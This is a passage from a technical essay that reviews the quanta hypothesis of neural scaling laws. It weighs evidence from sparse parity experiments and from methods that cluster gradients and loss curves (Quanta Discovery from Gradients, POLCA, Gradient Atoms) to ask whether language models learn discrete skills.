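The exponents matched the theory less well. For training steps, the theory predicts 0.4/1.4, or 0.29, but the measured value was 0.45. The main reason seems to be that networks learned rare subtasks faster than expected. A subtask ten times rarer should have taken ten times as long to learn, but it took only about 6.5 times as long. The exponent for weights was below α when α was small and above it when α was large. The exponent for data was too high when α was small, which Michaud and colleagues plausibly explain by when they stopped training. They stopped when the loss on unseen data was lowest, and the networks would have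 learned some subtasks later. When they counted those too, the number of subtasks learned grew with the amount of data about as predicted.

The experiment is a proof of concept, as Michaud and colleagues say. It has separate subtasks because they built them in. Parity is also an unusually favourable choice, because partial knowledge of it doesn't help. A network that has found two of the three positions still has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong, since the third bit alone can flip the answer. In language, partial knowledge nearly always helps. A model that can tell only that the next word is a noun, or only that it is French, has a lower loss than one that can't. We should therefore expect learning to be less abrupt in language than in parity, whether or not language consists of quanta.

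### Tokens that improve by degrees

To look for quanta in language, Michaud and colleagues examined the losses on individual tokens for Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion weights, not counting the weights that convert tokens to and from numbers. They excluded the largest model when fitting the scaling law because it broke the trend. If every token depended on a single quantum, and every quantum had the same effect, the losses would fall into two groups, one for tokens whose quantum the model had learned and one for the rest. Larger models would have more tokens in the first group. Larger models did have more tokens with a loss near zero, but the losses did not form two groups.

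Single tokens did not usually behave like parity subtasks either. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most it dropped at several. Borrowing terms from genetics, Michaud and colleagues therefore call a token monogenic if a model's success on it depends on a single quantum, as cystic fibrosis depends on a single gene, and polygenic if several quanta each improve the prediction. If models learn these quanta at different sizes, the loss on a polygenic token falls in stages, and with enough quanta the stages merge into a gradual decline.

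The tens digit in 347 + 415 could be such a token, for a model that writes its answers one digit at a time. A model that can't add has to guess among ten digits, for a loss of about 3.3 bits. If it learns to add the tens digits, 4 and 1, it narrows the answer to 5 or 6, and its loss falls to about 1 bit. If it then learns to carry, its loss falls to zero.

The same example is a problem for the derivation, which assumed that all tokens are monogenic. The derivation still works for polygenic tokens if each quantum lowers the loss by a fixed amount on every token that uses it, because these reductions add up. But here carrying lowers the loss by 1 bit if the model can add the column and by nothing if it can't, since knowing that there is a carry doesn't help if the column sum could be anything. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* objects more generally that the hypothesis treats skills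 as independent and additive, and so leaves largely unexplored how they depend on one another and combine.

The larger problem is that allowing polygenic tokens makes the hypothesis very hard to refute. Any series of falling losses across the seven Pythia models can be reproduced by a token that depends on at most six quanta, one for each drop. An abrupt drop can be explained by one quantum and a gradual decline by several, so no such curve could count against the hypothesis.

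Michaud and colleagues note that they had only one training run for each model size, so an apparently sharp drop in loss may be noise. They suggest training several copies that differ only in their random starting point. Suppose one trains ten copies at the size where the loss on a token seems to drop. If a single quantum is responsible, some copies should have learned it and others not, so their losses should fall into two groups. If learning is smooth, the losses should scatter around one intermediate value, which could count against the quanta hypothesis. The experiment would be a fair test for monogenic tokens, but it would help little with a token that supposedly depends on fifty quanta.

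A second kind of evidence would be quanta that recur across tokens. If each token had its own private set of quanta, the hypothesis would only be a complicated way of recording the losses. It is informative only if a limited number of quanta account for a much larger number of tokens, so the 2023 paper also tries to find groups of tokens that share a quantum by comparing their gradients. The claim that scaling only adds quanta would be contradicted if many tokens became reliably harder to predict as models grew, because larger models would then have to lose or replace some of what smaller ones had learned.

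Michaud and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and that it might be simpler to treat scaling as a smooth process than to suppose that most tokens are highly polygenic. When they presented the work in December 2023, Michaud said it was "kind of complicated" whether the hypothesis describes language modelling.

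A smooth process can produce a power law. If one approximates a smooth curve with N equal straight segments, the largest error shrinks in proportion to 1/N², and no segment represents a skill. Similar explanations of scaling, such as one by Jared Kaplan and Utkarsh Sharma that Michaud and colleagues cite, relate the exponent to the number of dimensions in which the data vary. Carrying may be a smooth process of this kind if, as Wen and colleagues propose, models estimate the carry with some noise.

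For tokens that improve gradually, I think the smooth account is the better default, because it explains the curves with fewer unobserved parts. The abrupt tokens are evidence for quanta only if they stay abrupt across repeated training runs. Both accounts might also be right about different data. The post *neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* describes a theory based on percolation, the branch of physics that studies how scattered pieces join into clusters. In this theory, a dataset may consist mainly of one smooth family of related examples, which models approximate more closely as they scale. Or it may consist of many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law, which models learn one after another as they scale, as with quanta.

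Sudden learning doesn't by itself imply that a network has separate parts to count. Gokhale (2023), in *The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks*, proposes that a network runs one whole algorithm at any moment and jumps from one algorithm to another during training, so there is always exactly one algorithm to count, even when abilities appear abruptly. For instance, a network learning a form of addition may begin with an algorithm that only recalls its training examples and later switch to one that works for all numbers.

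### Limits that interact

In the derivation, weights and data limit the number of quanta separately, so a model learns as many quanta as the scarcer of the two allows. Michaud and colleagues had doubts about this too, since in practice more data can make up for fewer weights, and vice versa. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* by training models with 72 million to 1.4 billion weights repeatedly on the same 100 to 400 million tokens. Having less data raised the loss more in larger models. The Chinchilla law predicts the same increase at every size, because it adds separate terms for model size and data.

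Xu and colleagues propose a law called SoftQ. As in the quanta model, size and data limit how many skills a model can learn, but in SoftQ the two limits blend into each other. SoftQ predicted the results of held-out training runs better than the Chinchilla law or Michaud's own quanta law. This suggests that the quanta model captures something about how size and data interact, but that its sharp limits are wrong. But SoftQ describes only the average loss, so its success is not evidence that the skills are discrete.

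The original model also remains in use where discreteness is convenient. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) concerns a model design that can provably carry out some computations that a standard one can't. This yes-or-no difference doesn't translate directly into a difference in loss on ordinary text, so the paper connects the two by adapting the quanta model, treating language modelling as a great many tasks, each of which a model has either learned or not.

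### Skills that compete

Michaud's model assumes that the time a network needs to learn a quantum depends only on how often that quantum comes up. In the parity experiment, networks learned rare subtasks faster than the model predicts. Liu and colleagues, a team that includes Michaud, studied a simpler case with two independent parity tasks, one of which appeared a tenth as often as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the predicted ten times. The network began to make rapid progress on it just as it finished learning the common one. They call this the domino effect.

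Liu and colleagues attribute this to the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. The simplest optimiser changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so the two tasks do not interfere. But Adam, which is much more widely used, rescales the changes. A related method, SignGD, moves every weight by the same small amount and uses the gradient only to decide the direction. As long as the common task has by far the larger gradient, it determines the direction for almost every weight. Once the network has learned the common task, that task's gradient shrinks to nearly nothing. The rare task then determines the directions, and the network learns it at full speed.

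They describe the competition with a formula. Let u_i be the part of skill i that the network has yet to learn, which starts at 1 and falls towards 0, and let p_i be the frequency of the skill. Then u_i falls at a rate proportional to

p_i u_i / (p_1 u_1 + p_2 u_2 + … + W)

where W stands for effort that the optimiser wastes, for instance because of noise. Suppose there are two skills with frequencies of 99 and 1 per cent, and no waste. At first the rare skill gets 1 per cent of the effort. By the time the network has learned 99 per cent of the common skill, it has learned less than 5 per cent of the rare one, but the rare one's share of the effort has risen to about 49 per cent.

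Liu and colleagues say that they share the premise of discrete chunks, yet in their formula a network can have learned 5 or 60 per cent of a skill. The original hypothesis treated skills as both distinct and all-or-none, but skills could be distinct units, each with its own frequency and course through training, and still be partly learned. In their simulations, whether skills look all-or-none depends partly on the optimiser. Lion tended to learn each skill either completely or not at all, while Adam left more skills partly learned. When they simulated networks with more skills than weights, skills had to share weights, and some got worse during training or ended up below the level of guessing. So more training does not always just add quanta, at least in simulations where skills must share weights.

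The two accounts also predict different scaling laws. If α is the exponent for model size, the quanta model predicts an exponent of α/(α+1) for training steps. The domino model, in which skills are learned one after another and each takes about the same time, predicts α. For the Chinchilla models, α was 0.34, so the predictions are 0.25 and 0.34 respectively. The original Chinchilla paper reported 0.28, which is closer to the quanta model's prediction, but a later reanalysis of the same data found a better fit with 0.37, which is closer to the domino model's. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 500 parity tasks, the measured exponents mostly lay between the two predictions.

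Inferring the frequencies of skills from a scaling law is also risky. Liu and colleagues simulated a network in which skills share weights and the r-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to 1/r. The quanta model predicts an exponent of zero for these frequencies, but the simulation gave 0.34 for model size, the same as for the Chinchilla models.

A network can also learn one skill after another because the later skill depends on the earlier one. Liu and colleagues trained a network on two parity tasks, each using its own pair of positions, and on a third task, the parity of all four positions. The network began to make progress on the third task right after mastering the other two. When they replaced the third task with the parity of four unrelated positions, the network took much longer to learn it, so in the original task it must have been reusing the first two answers in some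 way. Michaud and colleagues had already suggested that quanta might form a hierarchy instead of a list ordered by frequency.

### One coordinated change

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, count a function as a single quantum only if the model acquires it as one coordinated change in its behaviour. They also assume that at any moment the model has either acquired a quantum or not, and that any input either requires it or doesn't.

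By this definition, the number of quanta in an ability depends on how many steps the model took to learn it, not on how complicated it looks to us. Even a long procedure would be one quantum if the model learned it in a single step. Different quanta may also share weights, so a skill can be discrete in this sense without passing the test of separability inside the network. The definition is relative to a particular model, so the same ability could be one quantum in one model and two in another.

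For Minniti and colleagues, the quantum a model learns next depends on demand (the share of examples that require the quantum) and conditional complexity (how hard the quantum is to learn given those the model already has). In their example, learning to compute x⁸ directly may be very hard for a network, but it becomes much easier once the network can square a number, because squaring three times gives x⁸. The time needed to learn a quantum is roughly proportional to its conditional complexity divided by its demand, so the model tends to learn first the available quantum with the highest ratio of demand to conditional complexity.

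For example, suppose that 10 per cent of the examples require carrying, which has a complexity of 10 in some arbitrary unit, and 5 per cent require adding a single column, which has a complexity of 2. The ratios of frequency to complexity are 0.01 and 0.025, so the model learns to add columns first, although fewer examples require it. If learning to add columns cuts the complexity of carrying to 2, the ratio for carrying rises to 0.05 and the model is likely to learn it next.

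To test the theory, Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 64 parity tasks, each with two hidden positions and its own frequency. The loss on each task fell abruptly, at a different time from the others, while the average over all tasks fell smoothly. The drop in the average took 22.6 times as long as the typical drop on a single task. Michaud and colleagues found the same pattern with 500 subtasks. The network generally learned more frequent tasks first, with a correlation of −0.80 between frequency and the time of learning. In four more runs the correlation was between −0.63 and −0.77, so something besides frequency also affected the order.

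A second experiment tests polygenic tasks in a way that they have not been tested in natural text. Each of 32 tasks combined two parities using NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. One parity was private to the task and the other was shared with seven other tasks. Minniti and colleagues could work out the possible losses in advance. A network that has learned neither parity can do no better than 0.81 bits, since the answer is 1 three-quarters of the time. A network that has learned one can reach 0.5 bits, because half the time that parity is 0 and the answer must be 1. Learning both brings the loss to zero. On the task that they followed most closely, the network learned the private parity by step 750. Its loss then stayed close to 0.5 bits for thousands of steps, until it learned the shared parity.

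A loss that levelled off at 0.3 bits would have contradicted the prediction. A gradual loss curve for a word in ordinary text cannot test the hypothesis in this way, because nobody has specified which quanta the word needs. However, the result comes from one run, and Minniti and colleagues caution that the plateau heights do not identify what the network computes internally.

### The same tasks, learned in a different order

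Minniti and colleagues also arranged parity tasks in families. For a parent task, the network must output the parity of certain hidden positions. For a child task, it must output the NAND of the parent's answer and the parity of some other positions. The network receives no information about the positions or which tasks are related. It can therefore learn a child task either by learning the parent and building on it, or directly, as an unrelated function of the bits.

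The network's choice depended on the data. Minniti and colleagues kept the tasks the same and varied only how often the children appeared relative to their parents:

| Frequency of child relative to parent | Children learned before their parent |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 |
| 2 times | 7 of 96 |
| 5 times | 73 of 96 |

When children were only slightly more common than parents, the network learned every parent first. When they were five times as common, it learned most of the children first, and the loss curve better fit the assumption that it was learning each child task directly.

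Two networks that give the same answers on the same tasks may have different quanta, because one learned a child task as an addition to its parent and the other learned it whole. If so, we cannot work out which quanta a model has, or how many, even from a complete list of what it can do. We would also need to know something about its training or its inner workings. The order of learning is only indirect evidence, though, because a network that learned a parent first might still compute the child without using the parent.

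Minniti and colleagues also derive scaling laws from such families of tasks, assuming that deeper levels have more quanta and that each is needed less often. They set the exponent for model size to 0.20, 0.25 and 0.34 in three experiments and measured 0.20, 0.26 and 0.32. The measured exponents for data differed from the predictions by 10 to 27 per cent and depended heavily on which part of the curve they fitted. In one case the theory predicted 0.17, but fitting the later half of the data gave 0.11.

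### Quanta in a model that names numbers

All of this evidence comes from parity tasks, in which the quanta are known. Minniti and colleagues then looked for quanta in a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained it on only 300 numbers of up to six digits, and it learned to write numbers in English, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346.

To find the quanta, they measured how much each stretch of training lowered the loss on each word the model had to write. They approximated these measurements by a sum of patterns, each of which applies fully to some words and not at all to others and has its own timetable during training. They kept adding patterns as long as the next one explained at least 3 per cent of the variation in its layer of the network. This gave 13 candidate quanta. The model learned three of them almost immediately and the others mostly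 between steps 250 and 1,500. They then built a second model out of these 13 units, with about a third as many weights. It chose the same next word as the original 84.7 per cent of the time, but it got only 45.7 per cent of whole numbers entirely correct, compared with 70.3 per cent for the original.

The 13 quanta are a reasonable summary of the model, but it is doubtful that they are its real parts. The on-or-off patterns explain 45 to 53 per cent of the variation, depending on the layer. An equal number of patterns that can vary in strength and sign explain 75 to 79 per cent. Much of what happened in training therefore does not fit an all-or-none description, even in a tiny model with a tidy task.

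Some of the units are also hard to describe as skills. Minniti and colleagues looked for the one or two properties that best described each unit, such as the position of a word or the length of the number. For one unit, the best description was that the model is writing the name of a single digit or that the number has five digits. These conditions seem largely unrelated, although a better description may exist outside their list of properties. No single component of the second model reliably handled zeros in the middle of a number, as in 3002, and the original Transformer made its largest errors on these numbers.

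The number of quanta also depended on the cut-off, as the same measurements gave 13 at 3 per cent and 22 at 1 per cent. Minniti and colleagues also wrote a short computer program that names numbers, and divided it into 20 quanta, such as selecting a group of three digits or deciding whether to write "thousand". A model built on this structure got 97.8 per cent of numbers entirely right, compared with 84.2 per cent for an ordinary Transformer of similar size. They also trained another Transformer on the correct answers while pushing its internal states to match that model's, which raised its accuracy from 84.9 to 94.7 per cent, and from 61.7 to 89.0 per cent for numbers with zeros in the middle.

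These gains show that the program's 20 quanta are a good way to teach the task, but not that a Transformer without such help would divide it the same way. Minniti and colleagues have not yet shown that the method finds the same units in a second training run, and have not tried it on natural language.

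## Skills found by clustering gradients and loss curves

Minniti and colleagues could judge the units they found in a small network because they had written a program for its task, which was naming numbers. Nobody has such a program for ordinary text, so researchers have tried to identify skills from the model itself. They record how thousands of predictions respond to changes in the weights, use an algorithm to group the predictions that respond similarly, and then look for what each group has in common. This method doesn't require researchers to name the skills first, and it can find a skill that every model shares, which factor analysis would miss.

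### What similar gradients show

Michaud and colleagues reason that if a model uses the same module for two predictions, changing the weights in that module will affect both, so both gradients should be large there, near zero elsewhere, and similar in direction. If the model uses different modules, the gradients should hardly overlap. The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

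Similar gradients show only that training on one example would help with the other. If a model takes a small training step of size η on example i, its loss on example j changes by about −η × (g_i · g_j), where g_i and g_j are the two gradients and g_i · g_j is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The loss on j falls if the gradients point in broadly the same direction. Lindsey, Khajah and Mozer applied the same idea to students' exercises, though here the practice is a single small training step.

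Training on one example can fail to help with another that uses the same machinery, and can help with one that uses different machinery. Suppose that a model estimates each carry with some noise, as Wen and colleagues propose, and that its estimate is slightly too high on one sum and slightly too low on another. The same weights produced both estimates, but the estimates need opposite corrections, so the cosine similarity between their gradients may be close to −1. Conversely, two predictions of the word "to" may have similar gradients only because both gradients make "to" more likely, even if the model computed the predictions differently.

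Gradients contain information that the meaning of a text doesn't reveal. *GradientSpace* (Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) compared the similarity of embeddings with the similarity of gradients in Llama 2 7B for 500 pairs of sentences, and found that the two were poorly correlated. This result isn't evidence that the extra information is about the model's internal mechanisms, which is the part of the argument that most needs support.

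### Quanta Discovery from Gradients

Michaud and colleagues turned the reasoning into a method, Quanta Discovery from Gradients, and applied it to the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million weights outside its embedding layers:

1. They selected 10,000 tokens of held-out text to which the model gave a probability of more than 90 per cent. A model that can't predict a token has no mechanism for it to find, and they expected easy tokens to be more often monogenic. They left out tokens that the model could have copied from earlier in the passage.
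2. They computed the gradient for each token. They ignored the weights that convert tokens to and from numbers, because these might reflect which tokens were involved more than how the model processed them.
3. They scaled every gradient to the same length, computed the cosine similarity of each of the roughly 50 million pairs, and converted it to a score between 0 and 1 based on the angle.
4. They used spectral clustering, which treats the tokens as a network with stronger links between more similar tokens, and cuts the network into a chosen number of groups while breaking as few strong links as possible. They chose 400.

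Many of the 400 clusters had a recognisable theme. In one, the model continued numerical sequences, so the correct tokens were various numbers. Most clusters, however, involved a single predicted token, usually predicted for a consistent reason. The same was true of a model trained on simple children's stories. One of its clusters consisted of "time" after "Once upon a", and another of commas after opening phrases such as "A few moments later". A more interesting one contained nouns that the story had already mentioned, such as "wagon" in a story about a boy who gets his wagon back.

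Michaud and colleagues left out copied tokens partly because they were so common, but also because early experiments had trouble clustering them together. This is a warning about the method, because copying is one of the best-studied mechanisms in language models, and a method that groups tokens by mechanism should have found it easily. A plausible explanation is that the gradients depend heavily on which token comes next, and copied tokens differ from one another.

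The sample was also very small for the theory it was meant to support. If the quanta model were right, with the exponent of 0.083 measured for Pythia, and these tokens were representative of text, about 58 per cent of them would depend on quanta rarer than the 400th. Each of those quanta would appear at most about once in 10,000 tokens, so an algorithm that must produce 400 groups would have to put many unrelated tokens together. The tokens were not representative, since the model predicted all of them confidently, but the problem would remain unless the model had learned only a few hundred quanta.

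Michaud and colleagues next tested whether the cluster sizes followed the power law that the quanta hypothesis assumes. They ranked the clusters by size and plotted size against rank on logarithmic scales, where a power law gives a straight line. The predicted slope was −1.08. They had no principled way to choose the number of clusters, so they repeated the clustering with many different numbers and drew a line along the outer edge of all the curves. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the slope of this line was −1.24.

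The estimated uncertainty in the measured slope is 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the predicted slope of −1.08, but also with many others. For example, the exponent of 0.34 from the Chinchilla law implies a slope of −1.34, which is closer to the measured value. Yet the exponents behind these two slopes imply very different numbers of additional quanta that a model must learn to halve its reducible loss.

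The method gave too shallow a slope when tested on a problem with a known answer. For 500 sparse parity tasks whose frequencies had a slope of −1.4, it gave about −1.1. If it flattened the slope for language by the same amount, the true value would be near −1.5, well away from the prediction. Word frequencies may also help explain a slope near −1. They roughly follow a power law with that slope in ordinary text, and most of the clusters contain a single predicted token, so cluster sizes may partly reflect how common those tokens are.

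### Loss curves split by direction

Quanta Discovery from Gradients puts each token in exactly one cluster, although Michaud and colleagues think most tokens depend on several quanta. Kangaslahti and colleagues designed POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation) to avoid this limitation. It divides the change in an example's loss among directions in which the weights moved during training, and clusters the examples separately for each direction, so one token can belong to several clusters.

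To choose the directions, POLCA goes through the checkpoints in order and at each one adds the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, at right angles to those already chosen. Then, for every example, direction and interval between checkpoints, it calculates

change in loss along the direction ≈ (slope of the example's loss along it) × (distance the weights moved along it)

with a small correction for curvature. Suppose the weights move 0.1 along one direction and 0.2 along another, and an example's loss has slopes of −3 and +1. The two changes are −0.3 and +0.2. The ordinary loss curve falls by only 0.1, which hides a larger gain and a loss. Adding up the changes over training gives each example one curve per direction.

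Finally, POLCA discards directions along which the average loss rises, and for each remaining direction it discards the tokens whose own loss rises. This second step removed an average of 2,361 of the 5,000 tokens in the addition experiment. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN groups the remaining curves. It determines the number of clusters from the data, though the user sets a minimum cluster size. It can also leave outliers ungrouped.

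Although POLCA uses loss curves, it is closely related to gradient clustering, because the slope of an example's loss along a direction is one component of that example's gradient. Quanta Discovery from Gradients compares whole gradients at the end of training, while POLCA compares single components throughout training. The distance the weights move along a direction is the same for every example, so a sudden large move bends the curves of all the examples sensitive to that direction at the same moment. Shared timing is therefore partly a product of the method, which makes it weaker evidence of a shared skill than it appears.

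Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on their small model that adds three-digit numbers, which has about nine million weights. They labelled each of the four digits of an answer by its position and by whether it needed a carry from the column to its right. Clustering the plain loss curves recovered the digit positions fairly well, because the model learned different positions at different times. For carrying, they looked for the purest cluster, meaning the one with the highest share of tokens that need a carry:

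| What the algorithm clustered | Purity for carrying | Share of carries in that cluster | Clusters with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss curves | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weights | 0.79 | 0.77 | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.90 | 0.66 | 3% |
| POLCA with directions of sharpest curvature | 0.97 | 0.74 | 36% |

If the numbers are random, 45 per cent of tens digits and 49.5 per cent of hundreds digits need a carry. A cluster of hundreds digits unrelated to carrying would therefore have a purity of about 0.51. A purity of 0.97 is good evidence that POLCA detects something that the plain loss does not show.

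The experiment is weaker evidence that POLCA could discover carrying by itself. Kangaslahti and colleagues used the labels to find the purest cluster among those from up to 50 directions, and chose the clustering settings that worked best on this task. That cluster missed about a quarter of the carries, even after excluding the tokens that HDBSCAN treated as outliers. The three purest clusters, with purities of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90, all captured carrying, so counting clusters would count one skill several times.

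The success of random directions suggests that, for finding carries, splitting the loss matters more than choosing the directions carefully. That would help in larger models, where curvature takes a lot of compute to calculate. Careful choice matters much more for finding late breakthroughs, which are learning events after the overall loss has flattened out.

Kangaslahti and colleagues argue that a breakthrough suggests "a naturally discrete category", which a model has either learned or not. Their measure can't establish this, because it only checks whether the point where a curve accelerates most comes after step 1,000, and even a gradual curve has such a point. The 36 per cent figure shows that many groups of tokens had their main change late in training, but not that the change was abrupt.

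### English clusters and their labels

For natural language, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia and applied POLCA to 12,600 tokens. They had no true labels to compare the clusters with, so they labelled each cluster by its grammar. A program tagged each token and the three before it by part of speech, then found the smallest set of tags that covered 70 per cent of the cluster at each of the four positions. They called a label simple if it needed at most two tags, such as "any token after punctuation". They refined the labels by hand, using the most frequent tokens and the ten examples nearest the cluster's centre.

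Of the 26 directions along which the average loss fell, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. That would be unlikely if the clusters were random, because no two parts of speech make up 70 per cent of ordinary English. One cluster contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Clustering plain loss curves yielded only one fairly simple skill, completing nouns that span several tokens.

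These labels can describe only grammar, so a cluster of tokens that all required some historical knowledge, for example, would get no simple label. Kangaslahti and colleagues think the clusters they set aside probably include interpretable skills. A label may also be broader or narrower than the skill, since up to 30 per cent of a cluster can fail to fit it.

Two of the English clusters could count as either one skill or two. One cluster consists of appositives, phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France". The other consists of similar noun phrases that are not appositives, such as items in a list. Along the same direction, the loss on one cluster tended to rise when the loss on the other fell. The loss curves fit two skills that compete for the same weights, but they also fit one skill, telling appositives from lists, whose two kinds of example pull the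 weights in opposite directions.

### Splitting each gradient into atoms

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) applied similar reasoning to fine-tuning, the further training of a model already trained on general text. The method breaks each document's gradient into a sum of a few shared directions, or atoms, so one document can involve several atoms.

Rosser fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 4B model on 5,000 documents, each an instruction with its answer, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. Rosser then computed a gradient for each document, compressed it from 2.2 million numbers to 6,800, and rescaled it so that a step of a given size had roughly the same effect on the loss in every direction. Finally, Rosser used an algorithm to search for 500 vectors, called atoms, that could be combined to reconstruct the gradients, with a penalty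 for using many atoms per document.

Rosser measured each atom's coherence, the average cosine similarity of the original gradients of the 20 documents that used it most. Only 5 of the 500 atoms scored above 0.5, and 43 scored above 0.1. The top five covered short factual questions, grammar editing, yes-or-no classification, simple arithmetic, and sorting items into several categories. Rosser regards most of the 457 atoms that scored 0.1 or lower as noise or overly broad mixtures.

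The coherent atoms correspond to kinds of task, such as arithmetic or editing, rather than topics such as science or history. But the same ability often appears at several levels of detail. Separate atoms cover simple arithmetic, multi-step arithmetic with unit conversions, mathematical word problems, and calculations such as greatest common factors. Grammar correction has three atoms and code generation has five.

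The penalty affects how finely the method divides the documents. With a penalty of 0.01, a typical atom involved about 2,500 of the 5,000 documents. With 0.1, the value Rosser used, it involved about 100, and with 1.0 the method assigned no documents to any atom. The number of atoms, 500, is also set in advance, so it isn't a count of what the model learned.

The strongest part of the study is its intervention. Rosser converted five atoms back into changes to the model's added weights, applied them at five strengths in both directions, and measured how often the model's answers showed the target behaviour on 100 questions, about 60 of which invited it:

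| Atom | Coherence | Unaltered model | Highest rate achieved | Lowest rate achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.65 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.20 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.11 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.10 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.10 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The rise in bulleted lists from 33 to 94 per cent is strong evidence that the atom has something to do with making lists. The reductions are weaker evidence, because damaging a model in almost any way can stop it from producing a particular format. At high strengths, the change for yes-or-no answers made the model incoherent. Applying random changes of the same size would show how much of each effect is specific to the atom.

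Of the five atoms, the bulleted-list atom had the largest steering effect and nearly the lowest coherence. Coherence and steering therefore seem to measure different things, and Rosser points out that steering also depends on how often the model already shows the behaviour. Keeping only highly coherent atoms would discard the one that steered best.

### Useful clusters

Sridharan and colleagues judged clusters by whether they improve training. They called the clusters "latent skills" and trained a separate adapter on each one. A small classifier then picked an adapter for each new prompt. They chose the number of clusters with the best silhouette score, which measures how much closer examples lie to their own cluster than to the next nearest.

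One study clustered the gradients of 12,000 examples from finance, children's stories, programming and mathematics. It found seven clusters, some of which spanned more than one subject. One mixed programming terms such as "function" and "return" with "price" and "calculate". Mathematics was spread over a cluster of formal notation and another about primes, matrices and loops. With one adapter per gradient cluster, Llama 2 7B answered 59.1 per cent of test questions correctly, compared with 53.3 per cent for clusters of similar texts, 48.1 per cent for a single adapter trained on everything, and 38.3 per cent for random groups.

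These results are good evidence that the gradient clusters are useful, but they don't show that the division into seven is a fact about the model, since a developer might do as well with other clusters. The clusters are also easier to recognise from the text than the study of sentence pairs would suggest. Assigning each prompt to the cluster with the most similar average embedding was 95.1 per cent accurate, and the trained classifier reached 99.4 per cent. Most of what separates the clusters is therefore visible in the prompts, at least for material this varied.

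The clusters might not have been found from the text alone. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) describes skills found in a model's activations, its internal activity while it processes text. When the researchers grouped embeddings of the same 50,000 reasoning examples, the silhouette score was at most 0.056 for every number of clusters from two to ten. By a common rule of thumb, a score below 0.25 means there is essentially no structure.

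### Telling a skill from an artefact

Spectral clustering would return 400 clusters even if the gradients were random numbers. A cluster is better evidence of a skill if it disappears when we remove the relevant information, reappears in other models and under other methods, and predicts what happens when we change the model.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied a related method, the most fully checked of these, to a Pythia model with 14 million weights. They made many slightly altered copies of the model, mostly with changes that kept the loss low. For each token, they measured how its loss varied across the copies together with the effect of altering each of 32 components, such as the attention heads that move information between positions in a text. Grouping 780,000 tokens by these measurements gave 510 clusters.

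The same symbol was often put in different clusters depending on its use. Asterisks that meant multiplication were in a different cluster from asterisks that marked italics, while different letters used as variables after a multiplication sign were in the same cluster. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90 per cent of their examples.

As a control, Gordon and colleagues altered the weights with random noise that ignored the shape of the loss. This still produced 288 clusters, but they were smaller on average and less varied, and they no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. These differences support the claim that the full method detects something about how the model uses a token. But a much cruder measurement can also find a few hundred clusters, so the number of clusters alone means little.

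None of these studies reports clusters from several training runs that differ only in their random starting point. One could test whether the clusters recur by training ten copies of a model, clustering the same tokens in each, and counting how often two tokens that share a cluster in one copy also share one in another, compared with chance. This would take little compute for small models like the one that adds.

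Gordon and colleagues found that tokens clustered together in the 14-million-weight model were generally still close together in five larger models, with up to 1.4 billion weights, whereas random groups of tokens were not. But when they searched for clusters in the larger models themselves, they found fewer, between 241 and 358. If each cluster were a quantum, larger models should have more. They suggest that measurement gets harder in larger models and that a token there may respond to more patterns at once, making the clusters less distinct. The number of clusters therefore can't be taken as the number of skills.

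They also compared their clusters with the features found by sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break a model's internal activity into separate patterns. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8 per cent) had a matching feature, meaning one that was unusually active on at least 80 per cent of the cluster's sampled tokens. Nearly all of these features were active on less than 5 per cent of tokens from other clusters. The two methods agree here, but the test was not very demanding. The comparison drew on about 98,000 features from a larger model, and a feature that responds only to one symbol could match a cluster made up of that symbol.

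The most direct way to check whether a cluster is one skill is to look at how the model makes the predictions in it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) used variants of Quanta Discovery from Gradients to cluster the predictions of a Pythia model with 70 million weights. It then estimated how switching off internal features would change the predictions, to identify which features mattered for each cluster. Two clusters that had each looked like one skill turned out to involve several mechanisms.

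In the first cluster, the model continued numbered sequences. Some features detected a particular earlier number, such as the 3 in "A3", and others turned a number into the next one. These features work together, so we might still call the result one skill with two steps. In the second cluster, the model predicted "to" before a verb. It used one route after words such as "excited", as in "They were excited to", and another after an object, as in "They asked us to". The routes did not fully merge even in the final layer, so this cluster looks more like two skills with the same output. Grouping them together is the kind of error we would expect if the predicted token strongly influences the gradient.

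Nobody has yet done the corresponding experiment on carrying. Kangaslahti and colleagues identified directions in the weights along which the model appears to learn to carry. One could move the trained model's weights back along one of these directions and test the model on new sums. If it then failed on sums that require carrying, such as 347 + 415, but still solved sums that don't, such as 347 + 231, and if random weight changes of the same size didn't cause the same selective failure, that would be a strong case for counting carrying as a separate skill.

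## Whether composite abilities break down into component skills

Even if researchers could remove carrying from a model in this way, they would not know whether adding with a carry consists only of carrying and adding columns. Many uses of an inventory depend on whether composite skills break down into component skills. If they do, a short list of components can account for a very long list of composites, and we can predict how a model will do on a new task from simpler things it can already do. Otherwise, each composite may need its own entry.

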